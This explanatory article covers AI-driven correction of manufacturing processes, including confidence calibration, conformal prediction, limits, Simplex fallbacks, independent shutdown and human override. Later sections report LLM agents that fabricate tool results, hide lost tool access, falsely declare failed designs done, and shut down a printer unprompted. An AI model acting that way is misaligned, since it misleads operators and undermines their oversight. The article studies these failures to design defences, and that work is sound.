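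The list length and required share are set more cautiously for temperature because the nozzle heats and cools slowly and overshooting its target temperature is a safety risk.

After sending a change, CAXTON stops classifying until the printer acknowledges that it has carried out the command. Brion and Pattinson call this wait crucial for preventing the oscillations that delay can cause. But the plastic may take several more seconds to change after the acknowledgement.

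### What happened to the prints

The team gave printers deliberately wrong settings and compared parts made with and without correction. They corrected single-layer samples in several plastics, and also printed three kinds of full object:

| Object | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chess rook | 1 completed | 1 failed |
| Spanner | 3 completed | 1 came off the print bed, 2 had very poor surfaces |
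| Chess bishop, on an unfamiliar printer | 1 completed | 1 failed |

The contrast is clear, but five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The corrected parts were also imperfect, because the printer had laid some plastic before the corrections took effect. Since every part in the comparison received wrong settings on purpose, the results provide little evidence of what CAXTON would do to a printer that was already well adjusted.

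Brion and Pattinson report needless corrections that left imperfections in a part. They describe these corrections as rare but give no rate. They also saw settings oscillate, which could happen when an earlier bad region was still in the camera's view, or when the network made several wrong classifications in a row.

Another failure appeared when the team replaced the heated nozzle with a syringe that pushed out silicone. The thick silicone needed high pressure to pass through a narrow nozzle, and it came out some time after the plunger moved. The controller kept raising the flow while pressure built up, and during long prints it sometimes did not reduce the flow quickly enough to avoid an overshoot. Mayonnaise and ketchup, which are thinner, caused less trouble.

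### One image that fits two causes

A nozzle that is too high and a flow rate that is too low can both leave gaps between the printed lines. The reason is simple geometry. If a line has roughly a rectangular cross-section, its width is

$$w = \frac{F}{h\,v}$$

where $F$ is the volume of plastic per second, $h$ the height of the nozzle above the surface and $v$ the print speed. Suppose that a nozzle 0.2 millimetres above the bed should lay lines 0.45 millimetres wide. If the nozzle is at 0.3 millimetres, the lines are only 0.30 wide. If the nozzle is at the right height but the flow is a third too low, the lines are also 0.30 wide. The camera sees similar gaps in both cases.

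Brion and Pattinson tested such a case by printing a region with the nozzle too high and recording the network's outputs without acting on them. The outputs indicated both a lower nozzle and more flow. They regard this as a strength, since either change can close the gaps, and they argue that the 84.3% accuracy understates the system's performance because the test counts only one answer as correct.

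That is a fair argument about the appearance of the lines, but the two corrections produce different parts. In the example, increasing the flow by half closes the gaps but leaves the first layer 0.3 millimetres thick, so the part is 0.1 millimetres too tall. On the next layer the nozzle rises by the usual 0.2 millimetres, and the extra flow is too much. If the controller made both corrections in full, the lines would be 0.675 millimetres wide instead of 0.45, the same problem as when two stations on a production line correct one error. CAXTON reduces the danger by making corrections in steps and checking again, but only a separate measurement of height would identify the cause.

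### What later printers improved

CAXTON's three classes indicate which way to move a setting, but not how far. *Quantitative and real-time control of 3D printing material flow through deep learning* addresses this by estimating the flow rate as a number. A Cambridge thesis, *Deep learning enabled error detection and correction for 3D printing* (2023), extends the work to parts that gradually deform with heat, a fault that a camera focused on the nozzle can easily miss. Correction has also become faster, and a system in *Spatiotemporal deep learning using infrared thermography* (2025) adjusted the flow within three seconds of a deviation and reduced the percentage change in part volume by a factor of ten.

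Li and Pattinson (2025), in *An Efficient and Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning Framework for Quality Assurance*, criticise the simple decision rules of earlier systems, including CAXTON, for often causing instability and new defects. They replaced the fixed voting rule with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller receives the share of the last 20 images assigned to each class, so it can respond differently depending on how strongly the classifications agree. In the last stage of simulated training, the image classifier was right only 70% of the time, which trained the controller to act more cautiously. The simulated mistakes were random, however, so this may not have prepared it for sustained errors, such as those caused by a reflection that lasts a minute.

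They also compared two waiting times on a real printer that started with 30% of the normal flow and a nozzle that was too cold. The controller needed 95 steps and 10.2 minutes to reach good settings when it waited three seconds after each change, but only 40 steps and 6.3 minutes when it waited six seconds. The longer wait made the correction faster because the controller no longer reacted to plastic that was still changing.

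Some overshoot remained. When a print began at 300% flow, the controller lowered the flow to 90%, raised it to 130% and lowered it to 75% before it settled at 95%.

Margadji and Pattinson (2025), in *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing*, addressed the problem that one symptom can have several causes. Their system, CIPHER, combines an image network with a language model that can reason about the process. Given 100 descriptions of printing conditions with the flow fixed at 100%, it proposed changes to other settings, such as raising the temperature for a plastic with a higher melting point. It sometimes recommended no change, and in one case it advised abandoning the print. Another language model graded the reasoning, so these results do not show how the parts would have turned out.

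CIPHER's flow estimates were off by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Its good range is only about 90 to 110%, so an average error could trigger a needless correction. However, the average covers flows from 30 to 300%, and the error near 100% may be smaller. Each correction took about 2.3 seconds, and Margadji and Pattinson acknowledge that conventional controllers respond faster.

### Why a network's confidence is not a probability

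A neural network's score is not necessarily the probability that the cost formula requires. A typical classifier produces one raw number per class, and a standard formula converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. This conversion does not ensure that answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. Training reduces the penalty by moving the score of the correct class toward 1, and this can continue long after the network classifies every training image correctly, so its scores on new images are often too high. CAXTON's vote shares have a similar limitation, because agreement among eight images out of ten does not mean there is an 80% chance that the setting is wrong.

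Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. To measure it, engineers collect predictions for parts whose true condition they know, group them by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A plot of the two is called a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on its diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps in one number:

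$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $n$ the total.

Calibration matters most near and above the confidence threshold for acting, so an average over all predictions can be misleading. Suppose that a model is 90% confident in 200 predictions, of which 75% are right, and 70% confident in another 300, of which 70% are right. The expected calibration error is only 0.06, but if the threshold is 80%, the controller acts only on the first group, where the model is overconfident by 15 points and the true probability of being right is below the threshold.

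A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It penalises both poor calibration and giving every part the same uninformative probability.

A model can become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise three kinds of printing defect on Philips shavers, using a few real images and many synthetic ones. Increasing the training set from 100 to 500 images per class raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, but it also raised the expected calibration error from 0.09 to about 0.25. Both measures are imprecise because the test set had only 24 images, of which 20 were classified correctly at the 83% accuracy level. In an easier test with two kinds of defect and 16 images, the estimated uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge was zero for the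 same type of model. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute this to the estimation method and the small test set rather than to a real absence of uncertainty.

Engineers can often repair overconfidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by one constant, chosen on separate data so that confidence matches accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that this greatly improves calibration but does not help the model decide which cases to decline. The constant makes all the scores more moderate but leaves their order largely unchanged, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one usually still does.

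A factory can also choose the threshold without treating the scores as probabilities. Engineers run the model on past parts, add up the cost of its mistakes at each possible threshold, and pick the threshold with the lowest total. Those parts need to have the same defect rate as the production line, or the engineers have to weight them to match.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Engineers set aside some labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For each example, they calculate a misfit, which measures how badly the model's output fits the true answer, for example 1 minus the score of the correct class. They then choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and find the threshold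 that is at least as large as about a fraction $1-\alpha$ of these misfits. For a new part, the set contains every class whose misfit is no larger than the threshold.

With 99 examples and $\alpha$ = 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest misfit. Suppose this is 0.6, so a class needs a score of at least 0.4 to enter the set. If the scores for low, good and high flow are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains only "low" and the controller can act. If the scores are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.04, the set contains "low" and "good", so the flow may already be right. If they are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the set is empty. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats an empty set as a sign that the input may belong to no known class, and the model gives no answer.

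The procedure guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. It assumes that the new parts and the kept examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical behaviour. Drift, which is one of the main reasons for having a correction loop, breaks this assumption.

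Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits the error rate only across all parts, and the rate among the answers the controller acts on can be higher. Suppose the guaranteed error rate is 10%, and that out of 1,000 parts, 800 get a single answer and 200 get a set containing every possible answer. The 200 full sets always include the right answer, so all 100 allowed errors could fall among the other 800 parts. The controller acts only on single answers, and 12.5% of those could be wrong.

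The guarantee is also an average over all parts. If 1% are defective, a model that labels every part "good" has 99% coverage and misses every defect. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, if they have enough examples of each. Rare operating conditions raise the same problem. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) warns that conformal sets can reach their target coverage on average while errors concentrate in conditions with little data. The guarantee also applies only to the model's prediction, not to the effect of the correction, so it cannot certify a whole controller.

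### Measuring more before deciding

An uncertain system can sometimes take another measurement. Dekhovich and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when to do this while inspecting images of semiconductor wafers. A learned policy chooses a small patch of the wafer, and a classifier then checks whether each type of defect is present. The system keeps examining patches until exactly one answer, present or absent, remains for every type.

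The system scanned an average of 61% of each wafer and classified 97.9% of the test wafers correctly. Accuracy rose to 98.4% when a second network classified the wafers that the system had scanned completely without reaching a decision. A network that always used the whole wafer reached 98.8%. The experiment used stored images, so the time saved on a real inspection machine may differ.

The results also show that an engineer could easily misread $\alpha$, the permitted error rate. When Dekhovich and colleagues raised it from 5% to 10%, accuracy rose slightly, from 97.7% to 98.0%, and the share of the wafer scanned rose from 56% to 70%. A higher $\alpha$ makes it harder for any answer to enter the set, so more sets start out empty and the system keeps scanning. They also note that the exact guarantee no longer applies once they use the final thresholds to decide when to stop, because those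 thresholds came from examples that stopped under a different rule.

For a measured quantity such as thickness, conformal prediction gives an interval. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses such intervals to choose raw materials for chip-making chemicals at Merck. It compares the whole interval with the control limits, not just the predicted value. If the limits are 95 and 105, a prediction of 103 looks acceptable, but an interval from 100 to 106 shows that the batch could fail. A correcting controller could apply a similar test to the process error. If the interval runs from 2 to 8 micrometres too thick, the direction of the correction is fairly safe, but if it runs from 2 micrometres too thin to 8 too thick, the correction could go in the wrong direction.

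### What declining to answer achieves

*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman, 2026) describes a classifier with an extra output that means "no decision". The researchers tested it on simulated data from soldering circuit boards, where it had to distinguish good joints, open circuits and unwanted solder bridges. Declining about 9% of cases raised accuracy on the rest from 95.1% to 98.2%. When they made the classes overlap more, declining about 10% raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.9%.

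In both tests, the model avoided about 33 errors per 1,000 cases. The second improvement looks much smaller because about 90 errors per 1,000 remained, compared with about 17 in the first test. Avoiding one error took roughly three referrals in each test. If reviewers are always right, abstention saves money as long as a review costs less than about a third as much as an error.

Butt and colleagues also had the model sort 266,170 real reports of medical device problems by severity. Declining 10% of them raised accuracy from 94.7% to 97.2%, and nearly perfect accuracy required declining about 30%. These are written reports about devices already in use, not production-line measurements, so the percentages may not apply to a factory.

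### Inputs unlike the training data

Abstention works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which is often not the case for unfamiliar inputs. An image that lies between two known classes tends to get moderate scores, but one unlike anything in the training data can get a very high score for the wrong class. For example, early versions of CAXTON's network misclassified very high flow rates until the team added examples of them to the training data.

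*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the effect on satellite images. On familiar data, declining the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. As the images became less like the training data, this benefit fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, declining those cases lowered accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports a similar failure on medical images from a different hospital. A new material, lamp or camera lens could change production images in much the same way, though neither test involved a factory.

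The controller therefore needs a check on the input that does not rely on the classifier's confidence. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues place an anomaly detector, trained only on good parts, ahead of their defect classifier, although they have not yet tested the whole sequence. Physical knowledge can also provide this check. The metal-printing model in *Physics-based prediction, uncertainty quantification and decision-making for IN718 crystallographic texture intensity* (2026) makes no prediction when the process is outside the range in which its physical assumptions hold. This rule can exclude a case that resembles the training data and allow one that is far from them but still within the valid range. The paper reports observed coverage but gives no strict guarantee, because the shift in conditions weakens exchangeability.

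When the change is permanent, the model has to learn the new conditions. Gao and colleagues had data from about 1,200 batches made over five years, a period in which a supplier moved to a different site. Retraining the model every five batches, or about every ten days, worked best for both sudden and gradual changes. The calibration examples need to be just as recent, since a limit based on material from the supplier's old site may be wrong for material from the new one.

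### The cost of doing nothing

When a model does not act, the machine keeps running with its current settings. In CAXTON, if no answer reaches the required share of votes, the controller treats the setting as acceptable. A printer with good settings therefore gets the same response as one the network cannot interpret. A safer design records "good" and "don't know" separately and alerts a person if "don't know" persists.

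The threshold calculation can also include the cost of asking a person for a review. Let $A$ be that cost, and assume that the person always decides correctly. Asking is better than doing nothing when $p > A/M$, and better than acting when $p < 1 - A/U$. With the earlier costs of €20 and €80 and a review that costs €4, the system should do nothing below 5%, ask between 5% and 80%, and act by itself above 80%. If a review costs more than €16, it is never worth asking.

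This assumes that the answer comes immediately. If the machine continues to make parts while it waits, and the correction was needed, the delay causes a further loss $D$. Asking is then best only when

$$\frac{A}{M-D} < p < \frac{U-A}{U+D}$$

With $D$ = €40, the range shrinks from 5–80% to about 10–27%. Above 27%, the system should correct the process without waiting, even though the correction may well be unnecessary. If the factory finds that unacceptable, it can look for a cheaper way to pause the machine, which would reduce $D$.

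Confidence thresholds are least useful when a needless correction could be disastrous. Suppose a needless correction would cost €100,000 and a missed one €100. The model should then act only when it is at least 99.9% confident. To be reasonably sure that it is right that often, engineers would need about 3,000 high-confidence cases without an error, all from the conditions in which the model will run. Few factories could collect that many for a rare fault. When changing a machine setting carries this kind of risk, a fixed limit on how far the model can change it is more dependable than any confidence score.

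## Limiting what the model can change and falling back when it fails

A limit on a process setting works even when the model is confidently wrong, because simple software can enforce it without knowing how the model chose the correction. The most basic form is a minimum and a maximum for each setting. If the model proposes a value outside this range, the software applies the nearest permitted value instead, which engineers call clamping:

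$$u_{\text{applied}} = \max\bigl(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_{\text{proposed}})\bigr)$$

The controller must detect when the limit reduces a correction. If it calculates a correction of 10 micrometres and the limit allows only 4, its list of pending corrections must record 4. Otherwise it will count the other 6 micrometres of error as already corrected.

Absolute limits still allow a jump from one end of the range to the other, so engineers also limit the size of each step. In a fast loop they need a limit on the rate of change as well, because small steps add up quickly. At one correction per second, steps of 1 °C can move a temperature by 60 °C in a minute.

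Both limits do harm when a large correction is the right one. Suppose a new batch of material makes parts 12 micrometres too thick, the tolerance is 5 micrometres, and the controller may reduce the error by only 2 micrometres from one part to the next. Four parts fail before the process is back within tolerance, compared with one if the controller could correct the whole error at once.

A cap on total movement limits how far a setting can go from its last approved value before a person reviews it. This protects against slow, persistent errors such as a biased gauge. In the earlier example of a gauge with a bias of two standard deviations, the controller put about one part in six out of specification. A cap that lets the controller shift the product by only one standard deviation reduces this to about one in 44, and reaching the cap alerts someone. Legitimate corrections for tool wear also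 count toward the cap, so engineers may need to measure it from the expected wear rather than from a fixed value. A controller that swings a setting back and forth can stay within the cap indefinitely, so catching this requires a separate cap on the sum of all changes, regardless of direction.

### How permitted steps can lead to a bad state

Two settings that are each safe in other combinations can cause a defect together. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) maps such combinations for laser printing of stainless steel, using models fitted to 279 simulated tracks. The map predicts a defect-free track at 200 watts and 500 millimetres per second, and another at 300 watts and 600 millimetres per second. But at 200 watts and 600 millimetres per second, it predicts a melt pool shallower than the powder layer, so the metal would not fuse properly.

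A controller can get close to that combination in small steps. Suppose it starts at 300 watts and 600 millimetres per second, and may set the power anywhere from 200 to 350 watts but change it by no more than 30 watts at a time. A faulty sensor keeps showing the melt pool as too hot, so the controller lowers the power to 270, then 240, then 210 watts. Every value and every step is within the limits, but at this speed the map predicts a sound track only between 228 and 358 watts.

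A cap of 60 watts on the total change in power would keep the controller from going below 240 watts. That is not enough if it can also raise the speed by up to 80 millimetres per second, to 680. Interpolating between points on the map suggests that at 240 watts, lack of fusion begins at about 640 millimetres per second. The designer therefore needs to limit the combination of power and speed.

A limit based only on power divided by speed, which gives the energy per millimetre of track, can miss defects. A setting of 200 watts and 600 millimetres per second delivers 0.33 joules per millimetre, compared with 0.51 for a sound track at 320 watts and 630 millimetres per second. But 400 watts at 800 millimetres per second delivers 0.50, almost the same as the sound track, and the map predicts that the long melt pool will break up into beads. The software therefore has to check power and speed as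 a pair against the whole map.

The limits should also keep some distance from the edge of the sound region, because an optimiser tends to choose settings close to its limits. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani searched the map for the settings with the least spatter (metal droplets thrown out of the melt pool), 12 of 17 searches ended with a melt pool less than 10 micrometres deeper than the minimum. Adding safety margins raised the median probability of staying in the sound region from 94% to almost 100%, assuming that power and speed vary by about 2%. When the model's errors were also included, the median rose from 72% to 91%. The margins increased spatter by a median of 36%.

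These figures come from simulations, not printed parts. The sound region grew from 6% to 29% of the map when the researchers moved one threshold within the range that earlier studies report. A factory would need to print test parts before using such a map as a limit.

Designers can also give the model less to change. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) let a learned policy adjust only the numbers in an expert's recipe, such as a feed rate or a waiting time, and the tuning of the simple controllers that follow the recipe. In simulations of an industrial polymer reactor, this performed nearly as well as optimal control, and engineers could still read the result as a recipe.

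The limits belong in software that the model cannot alter. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language model that operates a real thin-film deposition machine. The machine's control software rechecks every command against the model's permissions and enforces the safety interlocks, but it contains no information about the deposition process. Several process rules, including limits on film thickness and on how fast the power may rise, were project policy that the interlocks did not enforce. Such rules offer less protection if the model makes a mistake. The researchers have not tested these software safeguards against deliberate attempts to break them.

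### The Simplex architecture

Limits can block a bad command, but they don't supply a good one. The Simplex architecture adds a fallback controller to do that. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, describes a decision module that switches control of the process between a high-performance controller, which may be too complex for anyone to verify, and a high-assurance controller, which is simple enough to trust.

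Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) had already proposed the design for factories in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They describe a research department that improved yield and quality on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last attempt to modify the control program had stopped the whole process. With Simplex, a plant could try new software with a trusted controller ready to take over. To demonstrate this, Sha and his colleagues invited audiences to insert bugs into software balancing a pendulum, and they report that the bugs could not make the control worse.

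According to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the decision module only has to determine whether a command will keep the process within a region where it remains stable, not whether the command is the best one. It rejects any command that might take the process outside this region and allows the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

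This arrangement suits machine learning because the safety argument does not depend on the neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can change the high-performance controller without repeating the verification. They add that the method should not replace efforts to make that controller safe.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

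The decision module must act before the process reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "admissible" for states that satisfy all limits, and "recoverable" for the smaller set from which the simple controller can keep the system within those limits.

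Heated machines have the same problem. Suppose a plastic degrades above 260 °C and the fallback controller responds by switching off the heater. Heat stored in the metal keeps raising the temperature $T$, but the rate of rise $r$ dies away with a time constant $\tau$ of 20 seconds. The temperature therefore climbs by a further $r\tau$, and the fallback can respect the limit only if

$$T + r\tau \le 260$$

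At 245 °C and heating up by 1 °C per second, the plastic is still within its limit, but it will reach 265 °C whatever the controller does.

The rule also needs a margin for the time between checks. If heating responds with the same time constant, $T + 20r$ can grow no faster than the machine's maximum heating rate. With a maximum of 1.5 °C per second and a check every two seconds, the margin is 3 °C. The fallback should therefore take over when $T + 20r$ exceeds 257 °C, which happens above 237 °C when the temperature is rising at 1 °C per second.

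This protection depends on how accurately the engineers know the fallback's behavior. If the time constant is actually 30 seconds, switching at 237 °C leads to a peak of 267 °C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable region as the main constraint on safe switching. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, or the software can simulate the fallback from the current state at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complex systems and changing conditions, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

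The system also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If the model regains control as soon as the process is recoverable, it may repeat its mistake, and rapid switching can make a process unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until the process meets a stated condition, such as ten minutes at a steady temperature.

Switching abruptly between the two controllers can also disturb the process. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a weighted mixture of their outputs. When Sha and colleagues replace a controller, they first give the new one live data and wait for its output to settle. A fallback that already runs in parallel, as in the Liveline system, can take over without that wait.

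### Why emergency shutdown stays independent

Simplex protects a process from a bad model, but not from a failure of the safety software. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes the simple controller or the decision module, after which nothing guarantees safety. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that moves both to a separate chip.

Separate computing hardware does not help if the measurement is wrong. In the heater example, a sensor that reads 20 °C too low would delay the switch until the plastic was really at 257 °C, and the temperature would peak at 277 °C. Emergency shutdown therefore needs its own sensor, logic and means of cutting the power. The model should not be able to change the shutdown limits or reset the system after it has tripped. Another reason for separation, given by Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum in *Separating Safety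 and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, is that it makes the systems simpler.

Even a small overlap can remove most of the benefit. Suppose the control loop overheats the machine once a year, and the shutdown fails one time in 100. If the two are independent, an accident should happen about once in 100 years. If 5% of the overheating comes from a faulty sensor that the shutdown also uses, the shutdown will miss all of those cases, and accidents should happen about once in 17 years. The nitrogen freezer in Georgia had this kind of overlap because its interlock and controller relied on the same tube.

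### What counts as safe in the middle of a process

An emergency shutdown protects people and the machine, but it may ruin the part. In the earlier cooling example for a large 3D printer, a five-minute stop would let the layer below cool from its target of 121 °C to about 46 °C, and the next layer might not bond to it.

Restoring the old recipe can do even more damage. Suppose tool wear has moved the process by three standard deviations since engineers approved the recipe, and the controller has offset all of it. If the specification allows three standard deviations on either side of the target, going back to the original settings makes about half the parts defective.

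Keeping the current settings avoids a sudden jump, but the process keeps drifting. In the earlier drift example, the variance would double after 15 parts without correction. The model may also have got the current settings wrong, so returning to the last settings that a measurement confirmed is safer, if they are recent.

| Fallback action | When it is suitable | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
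| Keep the last confirmed settings | The process drifts slowly | Errors grow until someone intervenes |
| Restore the approved recipe | Tools and material have not changed since approval | It undoes valid corrections |
| Switch to a simple controller | The sensors are working | It acts on the same false reading |
| Finish the layer or cycle, then stop | There is no immediate danger | It adds material at bad settings |
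| Stop at once | People or the machine are in danger | The part cools, sticks or cures |

The right fallback action can change while a single part is being made, so the fallback needs its own test. Engineers should trigger it at different stages of production, including from settings at the edge of the permitted range, and then inspect the parts as thoroughly as any others. If 30 switches to the fallback spoil no parts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. A fallback that works with a new tool may also fail with a worn one.

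### Language models that control machines

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can act as an agent that reads instructions, images and machine data, then uses software tools to carry out tasks. An agent can respond to faults its designers did not list in advance, but it can also make a wider range of mistakes than a controller that outputs one number.

*LLM-3D Print* (Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani, 2024) describes an early system that controlled a real plastic printer. After each layer, the printer paused and two cameras photographed the part. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with no special training for printing, looked for defects, requested the relevant printer settings, planned a correction and sent the commands.

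The team printed a wrench and a piece of raised text. After a normal first layer, they reduced the flow of plastic by 25% and set the speed to 170 millimetres per second. The agent raised the flow and slowed the printer. The layers then improved, while those of the uncorrected parts got worse. Before the ninth layer of the wrench, the team disturbed the nozzle height by hand so that the agent could not find the cause in the command history. The agent recognised that the height was wrong and repeatedly tried to correct it. It found three of the four defects an expert had marked at that layer, but missed a blob of plastic.

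In another test, the printer made single-layer squares in two plastics, and the agent inspected them after each of four segments. The plastic covered more of the intended area as the print went on. *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani, 2026) reports that in compression tests of this earlier system, parts made with the agent had five times the peak load of parts made without it. Since the multi-layer tests began with reduced flow, they do not show whether the agent would leave the settings of a well-adjusted printer unchanged.

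Pausing the printer for inspections caused a new defect, because plastic oozed from the nozzle and left fine strings on the part. The agent reduced the stringing but could not eliminate it. Analysis took 15 to 45 seconds per layer, which is far too slow for a process that can go wrong within a layer.

In early trials, the agent sometimes shut the printer down, typically because it mistook persistent errors for a critical failure. Jadhav and colleagues responded by giving it a list of commands that left out shutdown, restart and permanent changes to the printer's software. The agent could still freely change many other settings, including bed temperature, speed and acceleration.

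More recent designs give the language model less authority. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system for process plants in which fixed software checks each recovery plan against the interlocks, operating limits and process dynamics. If no plan passes, a fallback takes over. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) treats the model as a planner that cannot execute its own plans. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) recommends testing the model's proposals on a digital twin and leaving the safety guarantee to a fast, verified layer.

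Changing settings only between parts also reduces the risk. Pak and colleagues used an agent to choose settings for sintering nylon powder with a laser, based on strength tests of earlier builds. The user could see the proposed settings and the agent's reasoning before each build started. The agent also had tools for changing the temperature and laser energy during a build.

### When an agent loses its tools

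A controller that loses its connection to a sensor should stop acting, but a language model may invent the missing information instead. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani found this when they tested AgentAM, their agent that uses Claude Opus 4.5 to advise engineers on laser power and speed. AgentAM gets its predictions from the map of simulated tracks. It does not control a printer, so the results concern the reliability of its advice.

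The agent used its tools reliably. It passed the correct power and speed to the prediction software in 98.5% of 325 runs, and every spatter value and defect type that the researchers checked matched the software's output. The software clamped all requests to the range of the simulations, 160 to 430 watts and 100 to 1,500 millimetres per second. In 50 runs with values outside this range, the agent always told the user that the software had changed them, but in eight of those runs it stated made-up limits. When the researchers added the true limits to the software's output, the agent stated them correctly in all 50 runs.

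The researchers then removed the tools but kept the instructions. In 80% of 725 runs, the model wrote a call to a tool that was no longer there. In most of these runs it stopped after the call, but in 18% of all runs it also invented a result and presented it as real. It never reported that it had lost access to its tools.

The instructions told the model to use tools for every quantitative answer, which probably encouraged it to invent tool calls. With a neutral prompt that gave only its role, it stopped doing this but still gave unsupported predictions, verdicts or settings in 90% of 505 runs that asked for them. Telling it to admit when no tool was available helped only partly. In 70% of the runs it admitted this but still gave estimates, and in another 16% it answered without admitting it.

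The researchers also built a guard, a fixed program that checks answers before the user sees them. It blocked every answer that contained an invented tool call and none of the 29 legitimate answers that the agent had given without using a tool. Under the neutral prompt, even an expanded version caught only 62% of the unsupported answers. When the prompt told the model to admit that it had no tools, the guard caught 11% of the answers that didn't admit this, mostly because the answers it missed gave a verdict in words instead of numbers.

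Filtering an agent's text therefore does not protect a machine well enough. Under a stricter rule, the control software would reject any command that does not refer to a recent measurement in the software's own records. If the sensor connection fails, the records contain no recent measurement, and the fallback takes over however convincing the agent's explanation is.

### Checking that a correction worked

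An agent with working tools can also finish its task and wrongly report success. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, measured how often this happens in computer-aided design. They gave four language models 13 tasks, such as designing a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and used software to measure the resulting shapes. They counted a silent failure when a model produced a valid shape and declared it done, but it did not meet the specification.

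When the models had one attempt and received no measurements, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. The models' average stated confidence was 97%. When they had to see measurements of the final design before declaring it done, silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%). Excluding one task with an ambiguous specification, the rate fell from 11.1% to 1.4%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model wait for measurements of its final design before it can declare success. In a further test, the models received the same kind of measurements but did not have to wait for those of the final version. Silent failures rose to 14 of 156, although the increase could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that "done" claims became less reliable, since 68% were correct in this test, compared with 96% when the models had to wait. Even with measurements, one model noted that a hole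 was only half as deep as required and still declared the part done.

These were design tasks with exact measurements of a digital shape, so the percentages do not apply to live machines. In a factory, the machine may also fail to carry out the command. An acknowledgement shows only that the machine received it, so the control software should also read the actual valve position or nozzle temperature, and then measure a part made after the change took effect. The researchers with the thin-film machine similarly check its films with a separate X-ray measurement.

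If the controller doesn't check that the machine has carried out each correction, a small fault can become a large one. Suppose parts are 10 micrometres too thick and the valve that should correct them is stuck. With a gain of 0.5, the controller commands another 5 micrometres of correction after each part, which adds up to 30 after six parts. If the valve then comes free, the next part is 20 micrometres too thin. Capping the total correction at 15 micrometres would limit that error to 5, but comparing the valve's position with the command would reveal the fault after the first correction.

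The final measurement has to allow for random variation. If a correction is expected to move the product by one standard deviation, a single part cannot show whether it worked. Comparing the average of nine parts made before the change with the average of nine made after it gives a standard error of 0.47 standard deviations, just enough to detect the shift. If the expected change does not appear, the controller should make no further corrections of that kind until someone has found out why.

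## Giving people a usable override

When a correction fails, a person has to find out why, and may also have to stop the controller before it does more harm. Factories can arrange this override in three ways. They can require approval before each correction, or let the system act alone and rely on people to stop it or reverse the change afterwards. The middle option is a veto, where the system announces a correction and carries it out after a set time unless someone refuses.

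| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Delay to a right correction | Harm from a wrong correction that someone catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing changes | Until someone accepts | None |
| Veto | The change goes ahead | The whole window | None, if the refusal comes in time |
| Stop or reverse | The change stays | None | Lasts until someone reverses it |

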